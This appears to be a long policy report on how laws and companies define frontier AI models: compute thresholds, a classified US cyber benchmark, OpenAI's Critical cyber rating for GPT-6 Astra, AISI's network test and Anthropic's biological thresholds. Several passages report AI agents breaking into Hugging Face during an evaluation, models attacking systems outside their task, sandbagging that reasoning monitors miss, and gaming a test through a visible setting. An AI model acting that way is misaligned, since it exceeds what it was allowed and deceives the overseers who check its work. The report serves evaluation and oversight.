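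This weakness is smaller when the company that distils Model M also trained it, which is usually the case. The state laws cover the larger model if the company releases it or uses it internally, and the company's safety framework may well lead it to test the student too, although the law doesn't require this. The weakness is greatest when a different company trains the student on answers it has collected from Model M over the internet, because that company may never have come near 10^26 operations itself.

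### How each law can change its number

The European Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 line through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. A delegated act is much quicker than amending the AI Act.

In the three states, only the legislature can change the compute threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and each year after, and send its recommendations to the legislature. It must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. An earlier draft of the state's law, SB 53, would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer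 Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, still lists which companies the law should cover as one of the choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

New York's new AI office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, and from January 2028 its yearly report must include any changes it recommends to the law. The equivalent report in Illinois is due from January 2029. If models keep passing the 10^26 threshold at the rate Kumar and Manning expect, about 80 will already be above it when the Illinois agency publishes its first recommendations.

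Officials who review the compute threshold will face pressure to raise it as the number of models grows, so that regulators can concentrate on the most advanced, and to lower it as training becomes more efficient, because dangerous abilities will need less compute. Epoch AI's essay adds that a new threshold would be enough only if the sole change had been a more efficient first stage of training. Distillation and reasoning training have also changed how compute turns into ability, so if officials review only the number, the capable student model would still fall below every threshold.

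## Defining the frontier by capability: the secret American benchmark

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the order against Anthropic's models, President Trump signed an executive order that defines frontier models by what they can do rather than by the compute used to train them. It directs agencies to build a test of cyber capability, such as skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Both the test and the threshold are classified.

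### Who designs the test and who decides

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled, gave agencies 60 days for the work and divided it as follows:

| Task | Responsible |
|---|---|
| Design the test and the rules for early access | Treasury Department, National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
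| Advise on the design | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), among others |
| Decide which models are covered | Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |
| Choose partners for early access | Developer and government together |

A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure that want to find and fix flaws in their own systems first. The 30 days end when those partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

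All of this is voluntary. An earlier draft proposed a compulsory 90-day review, but Trump called off the signing on 21 May over concerns about slowing American AI, according to The Next Web. The signed order doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model. It also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, so a company that disagrees with the NSA's decision can't appeal under the order.

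The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the programme is voluntary in name only. Its main evidence is the treatment of Anthropic in June, followed by OpenAI's agreement to limit the release of GPT-5.6 until the administration gave it "the green light" in July. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree, but the paper is right about the law. The ban on compulsory licensing limits only what officials can do under that part of the order, and they kept their separate power over exports, so a developer could decline the test and still face a licence requirement. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden also warn, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts.

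### The framework of August 2026

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but the administration didn't publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the text with staff from a wider group of companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among them. Nobody could scan or photograph the document, so the companies have largely had to rely on memory, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September.

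Outsiders know the contents only through people who attended or heard about the meeting. These people told Axios, whose *Scoop* (2026) was published the same day, that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The last two conditions were not clearly defined. A source quoted in September summed up the government's message to industry as "you know what I mean".

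These conditions don't match the order very well. The order's test covers only cyber capability, but a model could also pose a national security risk by helping someone make a biological weapon. "State-of-the-art" compares a model with its rivals, while a test threshold can stay fixed as rivals improve. The classified documents may reconcile the two versions, but a developer who has seen only the public order can't tell which one applies.

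During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) takes this to mean that the developer's own staff would have only restricted use of the model while officials examine it.

Attempts to obtain the text have failed so far. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which products companies could release (Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government first sent 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October it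 withheld 30 more records in full.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the list of those records includes a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages naming the trusted partners that could have early access to a covered model. The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework and continued afterwards. The list doesn't identify the models.

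The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security secrets, which applies to classified information. But in August, a White House official had defended not publishing it by telling Axios that the government doesn't have to broadcast everything that is unclassified, which suggests the framework wasn't classified. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding it.

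### The exemption for open-weight models

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the review wouldn't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Axios' sources added that the text explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release.

Suppose Model M is good enough at hacking to be covered, and its developer then decides to publish the weights. The model's abilities stay the same, but users can now remove its refusals, and the developer can't withdraw it. The model is therefore riskier, yet it is no longer covered. A review before release would also be more valuable than for a closed model, because the decision can't be reversed afterward.

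The best defence of the exemption is that many leading open models are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, since it depends on developers' cooperation. That explains why the government can't review Kimi K3 under the framework, but American developers of open models could cooperate. According to Nolan, companies that work with open weights don't know whether they may submit a model. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

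Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that the exemption could become harder to defend if open models approach the cyber capabilities of closed ones.

### What a capability test catches and what it misses

Leaving the exemption aside, a capability test can catch a small but dangerous model that any compute threshold would miss. If the student model distilled from Model M can break into a network as well as its teacher, it gets the same score. The paper *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Testing capability directly removes the first proxy.

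A capability benchmark gives its result late, because nobody can run a hacking test on a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer could test partly trained versions, which is roughly what the government wanted in July, according to Nolan. In August, officials asked for models as close to launch as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives a more accurate result, but by then the company has spent the money to build it and promised customers a release date.

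It may also have been running the model internally for months. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the break-in to early May, when agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A review in the last month before launch would do little to prevent that kind of accident.

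The score also depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose Model M solves a typical hacking task on 5% of its attempts, each attempt is independent, and the threshold is to solve half of the tasks. With one attempt per task, it solves 5% of them and isn't covered. It crosses the threshold at 14 attempts per task, when it solves about 51%. A threshold therefore means little unless it comes with a number of attempts, a budget and a set of tools. Nobody outside the government and the companies it has briefed can say whether the NSA's threshold includes these.

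The 2026 order tests only cyber skills, so it would not cover Model M if the model were a poor hacker but could guide a novice through making a pathogen. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, had a wider definition. It covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. It covered a model even if the developer had added safeguards. Under that rule, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, would always have been in the same category. The public part of the 2026 order doesn't settle whether testers switch the safeguards off.

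One practical argument for starting with cyber is that an exploit either works or it doesn't, so a computer can score thousands of attempts, while nobody can safely check a model's advice by growing a pathogen. The wider definition was also too vague to apply by itself. Biden's order therefore used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and one a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until the Commerce Department could write precise conditions.

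### What has to stay secret

The government has a strong case for hiding the test questions, as it did for hiding the details of the Fable 5 jailbreak. Developers who had the questions could train a model to fail them, and attackers could learn from them which attacks the NSA considers feasible.

The case for hiding the threshold is weaker, because officials could describe it in words, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and still keep the scoring secret. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that under the order developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and that the criteria will not go through the public comment process that federal standards usually do.

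In its October letter, quoted by Bot Mutiny, the government claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is difficult to believe of the whole document, which is supposed to explain how to contact the government, how it will protect a developer's secrets and how it will choose partners. Officials had already shown the text to several competing companies. Some passages may be sensitive, but the government concluded that it couldn't release even part of a page.

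Secrecy most disadvantages companies that weren't invited in August. If OpenAI has doubts about a model, it can ask officials it already deals with. If the developer of Model M is a newer company that wasn't invited, it has to rely on the public order and press reports. It can ask the NSA for a decision, but it can't estimate the answer before it designs the model or check the answer afterwards. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right have asked the White House to publish the framework.

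The government could allow outside checks without publishing the questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres with federal funding and security clearances, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models before the agencies decide. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centres' main advantage is that they don't rely on AI companies for money. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency they were checking than of the developers.

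### Other ways to define the frontier

Cyber skill is only one way to define "frontier". The Center for American Progress uses a common alternative, defining frontier models as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This relative definition fits the ordinary sense of the word and doesn't go out of date. But it would exclude a model trained only to find and exploit software flaws, however good it was at hacking, because it isn't general-purpose. The NSA's test would include that model if it were closed-source.

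A definition can also compare a model with those of a fixed date. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, at one stage covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training becomes more efficient, a definition like this still covers models that reach the same performance with less compute. But the threshold stays at the 2024 level while models improve, so after a few years it would cover cheap, ordinary models that nobody would call frontier.

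Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes a legal requirement for governments to test "frontier-defining models" before release. It singles out these models because their capabilities may be new, people understand their risks less well, and government expertise and sensitive data are especially useful in testing them. The proposal is considerably stricter than the voluntary framework on which Microsoft and other companies were briefed in August.

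Prioritizing models with new capabilities is a sensible way to use scarce experts. The first model that can take over a company network deserves months of their attention, and the tenth probably needs much less. But suppose Model M is the second. Another company released a model with equal hacking ability six months earlier, and the government tested it thoroughly. Model M's abilities are no longer new, so by Microsoft's reasoning it may not be frontier-defining. However, a different company built its safeguards, and they could be far worse than the first model's. Microsoft's plan reduces this problem by also calling for independent assessment by qualified third parties and for more outside scrutiny as risk grows. Model M would then be examined seriously, though perhaps not by the government.

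Under the EU's AI Act, the number of users is one of several criteria the European Commission can consider when it decides whether a model below the compute threshold poses systemic risk. The reasoning is that a fault in a model with 500 million users can hurt far more people than the same fault in a model with 500. Used alone, this criterion would rank a much less capable homework assistant with a huge audience above Mythos 5, which was among the most dangerous models of its time but went only to a small group of partners.

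A company's size or spending is the easiest thing to check. In the July version of their FRONTIER Act, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan made the heaviest duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending. Those duties would cover a very large company that had trained one harmless model above the compute line, but not a ten-person company that distils a model skilled at hacking from someone else's model.

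The final version of SB 1047 used cost instead, covering only models that took more than $100 million of compute to train. If Model M cost $120 million and the price of compute then fell by a quarter, a rival could train an identical model for $90 million, and the bill would not cover it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the bill would have let a state agency change the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

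### Letting an agency move the definition

All these definitions need revision as models change, and legislatures are slow. The same paper describes an arrangement in which Congress writes a broad definition into law and a federal agency issues a more detailed one and keeps it up to date. This combines the legitimacy of Congress with the agency's technical knowledge and speed. Biden's order worked in much this way, requiring the Commerce Department to update the order's technical conditions regularly.

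For Model M, the law might cover any model that could give substantial help with a major cyberattack or a weapon capable of causing mass casualties. Each year the agency would publish the kinds of test it uses, the number of attempts, and the result that brings a model under the law, but keep the questions secret. The developer could then run similar tests during training and predict fairly well whether the law would cover its model before the government decided. The law would cover a narrow hacking model or a distilled student model that scored high enough, whoever made it.

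The NSA's director can already change the definition, since the June order tells agencies to "develop and maintain" the test. The differences would be that the definition has a basis in law, is published and is open to objection. Trahan told readers of Nolan's newsletter in August that she wants oversight to sit in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

An agency's definition would be easier to challenge in court than one written by Congress. American judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and under the major questions doctrine they expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic or political importance. A vague instruction to regulate "frontier models" might therefore not survive a legal challenge. Congress would have to name the dangers and state plainly that the agency may change the tests and thresholds. Developers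 would also need notice of each change, because a model outside the category when training began could be inside it by the time training ended.

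## OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity

OpenAI publishes the wording of its capability thresholds, so outsiders can compare its ratings with the evidence. They can't do this with the US government's benchmark, which is secret. On 1 September 2026 the company announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the top level of its scale, in cybersecurity. No earlier OpenAI model had that rating. The company released Astra two days later.

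### The scale and who applies it

The rating scale comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on capabilities that could lead to severe harm. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts much lower, at just over 50 people or $1 billion.

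The framework tracks three fields, each with a High and a Critical level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement (doing the work of AI researchers). The table describes the two cybersecurity levels, with High based on the 2025 version of the framework and Critical based on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

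| Level | A model reaches it if it can do either of these | Safeguards must be in place |
|---|---|---|
| High | Make large-scale hacking easier by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Before release |
| | Do so by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help | During development and before release |
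| | Devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal | |

A hardened system is one whose owner has deliberately blocked the usual ways of breaking in. A High model can take over much of the routine work of hacking, while a Critical one can get through strong defences without human guidance. The framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one must be. OpenAI gives cut-off scores for its biology tests but not for its cyber tests, so the cyber rating is a judgement based on the evidence as a whole.

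OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide the level. Outside laboratories contribute test results but have no vote.

### The results behind the rating

OpenAI had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" a Critical rating for Astra, and it spent the next few weeks running further tests.

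One of these was ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a description of each flaw and has to write a working attack that exploits it. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspected the score was too high because some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that.

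OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. This lower score is more informative, and it was still far above GPT-5.6 Sol's. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The evidence closest to the Critical definition came from tests on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's security experts supervised the runs but weren't allowed to give the model ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked the model to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra started with an ordinary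 user's access and took full control within 12 hours.

Irregular, a security laboratory that OpenAI asked to test the model, found a similar improvement but a lower limit to the model's abilities. Astra solved 86 of the laboratory's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

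That conclusion casts doubt on a rating that depends on hardened targets. The two testers may have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI may also have pushed the model harder, since it ran Astra at a very high reasoning effort with up to 64 helper agents. Still, one browser and one operating system are weak evidence for "many" critical systems. In September, a strict reading of the threshold could have supported a High rating, but OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. It had a commercial reason to choose High, because a Critical rating brought delays and restrictions on customers, although a top rating also advertises the model's capability.

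### What the rating required

OpenAI can release a model rated Critical, but it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, even while it is still building the model. OpenAI planned both for criminals or hostile states using Astra and for Astra attacking something without anyone asking it to.

The second danger had a precedent in July, when agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August. It also encrypted stored copies of the model, monitored every internal task in which the model used tools, and required Astra to pass behavioural tests before employees could use it widely.

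One of OpenAI's tests recreated the conditions of the July incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and deliberately included surrounding systems that they could attack instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems 56% of the time, while Astra never attacked them.

For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers add further protection. OpenAI still found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write attacks, which OpenAI says it then addressed. Four outside companies looked for serious jailbreaks and found none.

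Approved defenders can apply for a more permissive setting called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI asked Astra for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is dangerous, it completed 2.4% of the requests under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The underlying model is the same in both cases, so the Critical rating describes its inherent risk, and the safeguards determine how much of its ability a given user can access.

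OpenAI's leaders decided separately whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and that decision is harder for outsiders to check. The leaders relied on an internal report that the company has published only in summary, partly because the full version could help attackers. The summary doesn't estimate how likely severe harm still is, but it does disclose a weakness in one safeguard, which is monitoring the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at keeping incriminating content out of that reasoning.

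OpenAI's next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, also met the Critical threshold, according to the 17 November system card, as reported in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). OpenAI again limited the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests to approved security users.

### The British test of December 2026

The best outside check on the rating came three months after Astra's release, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a simulated computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review its design.

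AISI planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier simulated networks, but not in Zero Energy. There, the models had to gain administrator control of the research part of the network without being told how. The median times and costs in the table come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), and the number of runs comes from Thesis9.

| Model | OpenAI's cyber rating | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
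|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in AISI's equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The results fit OpenAI's scale, since both models rated Critical succeeded every time and the model rated High never did. AISI concluded that the results support the Critical rating, in particular the condition about carrying out a new attack from start to finish. They add to OpenAI's own evidence from September, much of which concerned individual pieces of software. Taking over a company network also requires a model to plan, link many steps together and recover when one fails.

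OpenAI's scale does not distinguish between models rated Critical, because it has no higher level. In the table, GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job as GPT-6 Astra in about a third of the time and for less than half the money, but the two have the same rating. A customer or regulator who looked only at the rating would not see this difference.

### How far the test conditions matter

AISI ran all three models with their cyber safeguards off. That was the right choice for measuring capability, since a refusal would have shown only that the safeguards worked. But the public uses GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards on, so a member of the public who asked it to attack a company would first have to get past the refusals and classifiers.

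The network had automatic security software but no security team. A typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra lasted almost two days, during which a real company's staff might have noticed something odd and cut off the intruder. AISI's earlier simulations also lacked active defenders, as AISI acknowledged. The lack of defenders is especially important because, in Irregular's smaller tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at evasion 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it had improved in the other areas. The new models may therefore be much better at getting through defences but hardly better at avoiding notice.

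A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach more internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold, such as an infected laptop. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can move through a protected network, but not that they can break in from outside. Many real attacks start from a foothold, so the result is still relevant to defenders. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

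Zero Energy was also less hardened than AISI had planned. According to Zorz, the testers had to switch off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services and no employees. This could have made the task easier or harder, because a larger network is harder to navigate but gives an attacker more forgotten machines to exploit and more people to fool.

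None of these conditions explains away the main finding. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network, so the difference between the models is real. In April, AISI had reported the first success by any model on a small, weakly defended network with a planted route. Eight months later, two models succeeded on a much harder network the first time it was used. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing that network.

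The claim about capability is therefore strong, but all 23 successes came on one network, Zero Energy. They show that the Astra models can beat it reliably, and are much weaker evidence of how often the models would beat other networks. AISI has so far tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so nobody knows whether a rival such as Claude Mythos 5.2 would do better.

It is harder to judge how much real-world risk follows. OpenAI worries about attacks such as the disruption of industrial control systems, a program that spreads by itself through widely used software, or an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. Gaining administrator control of an invented company's research systems falls far short of any of these. To carry out such an attack, an attacker would also need several things the test did not measure: access to the model without its safeguards, a suitable target,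 a way to stay hidden and the intention to do great damage.

It did measure the price, which is low enough to be a concern. A typical success cost $168, which would hardly limit a criminal group that had a model without safeguards. Defenders can buy the same help, and a company could use such a model to find its own weak points before attackers do. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

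### Why a test result is a lower bound

Caputo and colleagues' point that capability results are lower bounds also applies to the British test. AISI described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not elicit it.

The times in the table show how much a time limit can affect the results. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, so at least six of its 11 successes took at least that long. If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, it would have recorded more than half of them as failures, and the model would have looked unreliable instead of succeeding every time. Similarly, AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions.

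Repeated failures don't prove that a model can't do a task. If Model M's true success rate on a similar network were 5%, it would have a 60% chance of failing ten runs in a row. After ten failures, its developer could say only that Model M isn't reliable at the task within that budget.

A flawed test can also make a model look better than it is, so a result is not always "a floor, not a ceiling". Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was partly due to what it remembered. In an older biology test, some unfinished versions of the model used the name of a setting that the testers had left visible to work out how many answers were correct. OpenAI has since retired that test. AISI's result is a floor for attacks on that network from that starting point but, because of the setup error, not for breaking in from outside.

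Developers have several ways to account for abilities that their tests miss. The most direct is to try harder to bring them out, as OpenAI did when it gave Astra helper agents, standard security tools and more than a day to work. Outside testers also help, because they bring different tools and have less reason to stop early. AISI didn't measure how much further a skilled person could get with the model's help, which would require a human uplift trial.

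Refusals are a particular problem because they lower a model's score even when it knows the answer. For the most sensitive biology tests, OpenAI uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. On other tests, it counts every refusal as a correct answer. In a set of 60 questions about the practical problems of making a biological weapon, this adjustment raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% cut-off. The adjustment probably overstates the model's knowledge, but in a safety test that is better than understating it.

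Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, is a harder problem because more attempts and better tools only help if the model is trying. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all of the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on purpose. OpenAI doesn't report that Astra held back without instruction in the tests behind its rating, but the company concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging if Astra attempted it.

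The remaining method is to act before the evidence is complete. OpenAI had already begun to strengthen its controls in August, when it could say only that Astra might be Critical. It also applies the High safeguards in biology as a precaution, although one of its four tests for that level came out below the cut-off. The drawback is that some harmless models will face restrictions they don't need. For Astra, the precaution looks justified, because the strongest outside evidence for the Critical rating arrived only after the model had been on sale for three months.

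## Anthropic's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, one for help with known weapons and one for help with novel ones. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the first, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the second. Ratings for biological weapons depend on indirect evidence and how people judge it, because nobody can run a test equivalent to the one British testers used to measure GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, in which they gave it a simulated network to break into.

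### What each threshold covers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, sets out both thresholds. This version took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. In its system cards, the company calls the thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for "chemical and biological".

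| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the model does | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replaces a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
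| Possible harm | Catastrophic damage | An event comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| What Anthropic does in response | Blocks dangerous requests with classifiers, vets users who need exemptions, looks for jailbreaks and guards the model against theft | Extends protections at least as strong to more kinds of request, and advises policymakers on detecting and responding to the likeliest threats |

CB-1 is mainly about how many people could do harm. If Model M could guide a chemistry graduate through making a known weapon, it would cross CB-1 even if every expert already knew how to make it. CB-2 is about harm that almost nobody can cause today. To cross it, Model M would have to do the specialist's job from the design of the weapon to its use, and saving a skilled team a few weeks wouldn't be enough.

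CB-2 also has a fixed baseline. Anthropic judges the team's need for a specialist against a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. It therefore can't argue that a new model adds little to last year's, which avoids the "boiling frog" problem of small increases in risk adding up unnoticed.

Crossing either threshold doesn't rule out releasing a model. For models above CB-2, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers wouldn't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Making that argument would probably require much better protection against theft. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, so at CB-2 it promises only the shorter list in the table.

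### From safety levels to arguments

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, used a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter controls than the last. The term originally referred both to models and to the safeguards around them. In October 2024 Anthropic limited it to the safeguards and introduced separate capability thresholds to determine when a model needed the next set. All its models were then at ASL-2, according to the announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

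Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February 2026, after more than two years of experience with its benefits and shortcomings. The new version calls for a convincing argument that the risk is low, instead of listing the controls that future, more capable models will need. ASL-3 is still the name for the protections Anthropic already uses at CB-1.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. First, it had found fixed lists "overly rigid", which is plausible, since a control specified in 2023 may be useless against a jailbreak invented in 2026. Second, the old policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did, and the company now argues that pausing while less careful developers carried on could make the world less safe.

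The argument about competition is harder to accept as a reason for changing a safety promise, because a promise to hold back matters most when rivals are not holding back. The change also makes the policy harder to check, because an outsider can find out whether a company has a particular control but has to judge whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment.

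### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model's help than without it. To measure it, researchers recruit people with similar skills and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups get the same task, the same amount of time and ordinary tools such as internet search, but only one group can use the AI model. Graders then score the work, ideally without knowing who had the model, and the researchers compare the groups' success rates.

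Random assignment matters because the most capable people might otherwise choose the group with the model, and researchers would then mistake their skill for the model's effect. The group without the model is just as important, because if 30% of people succeed with Model M, the uplift could be large or zero, depending on how many would have succeeded with a search engine.

Anthropic has used uplift trials itself. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, lists two, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. Trials in which participants write a plan are safer and quicker than laboratory work, but a good plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out.

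In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 novices to work on a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, either with the internet and AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core set of tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The difference was not statistically significant, but the group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. The researchers pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in success to success being more than two and a half times as likely.

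The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence against a smaller effect, because so few people in either group finished. If AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A doubling could matter a great deal, since a group of attackers may need only one member to succeed.

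The models were also old by the time the results appeared in February 2026, and Opus 5.5 came out seven months later. Laboratory trials are slow, and Anthropic released Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within about five months. A developer that relied on a trial of each model would usually get the results after it had released the next one.

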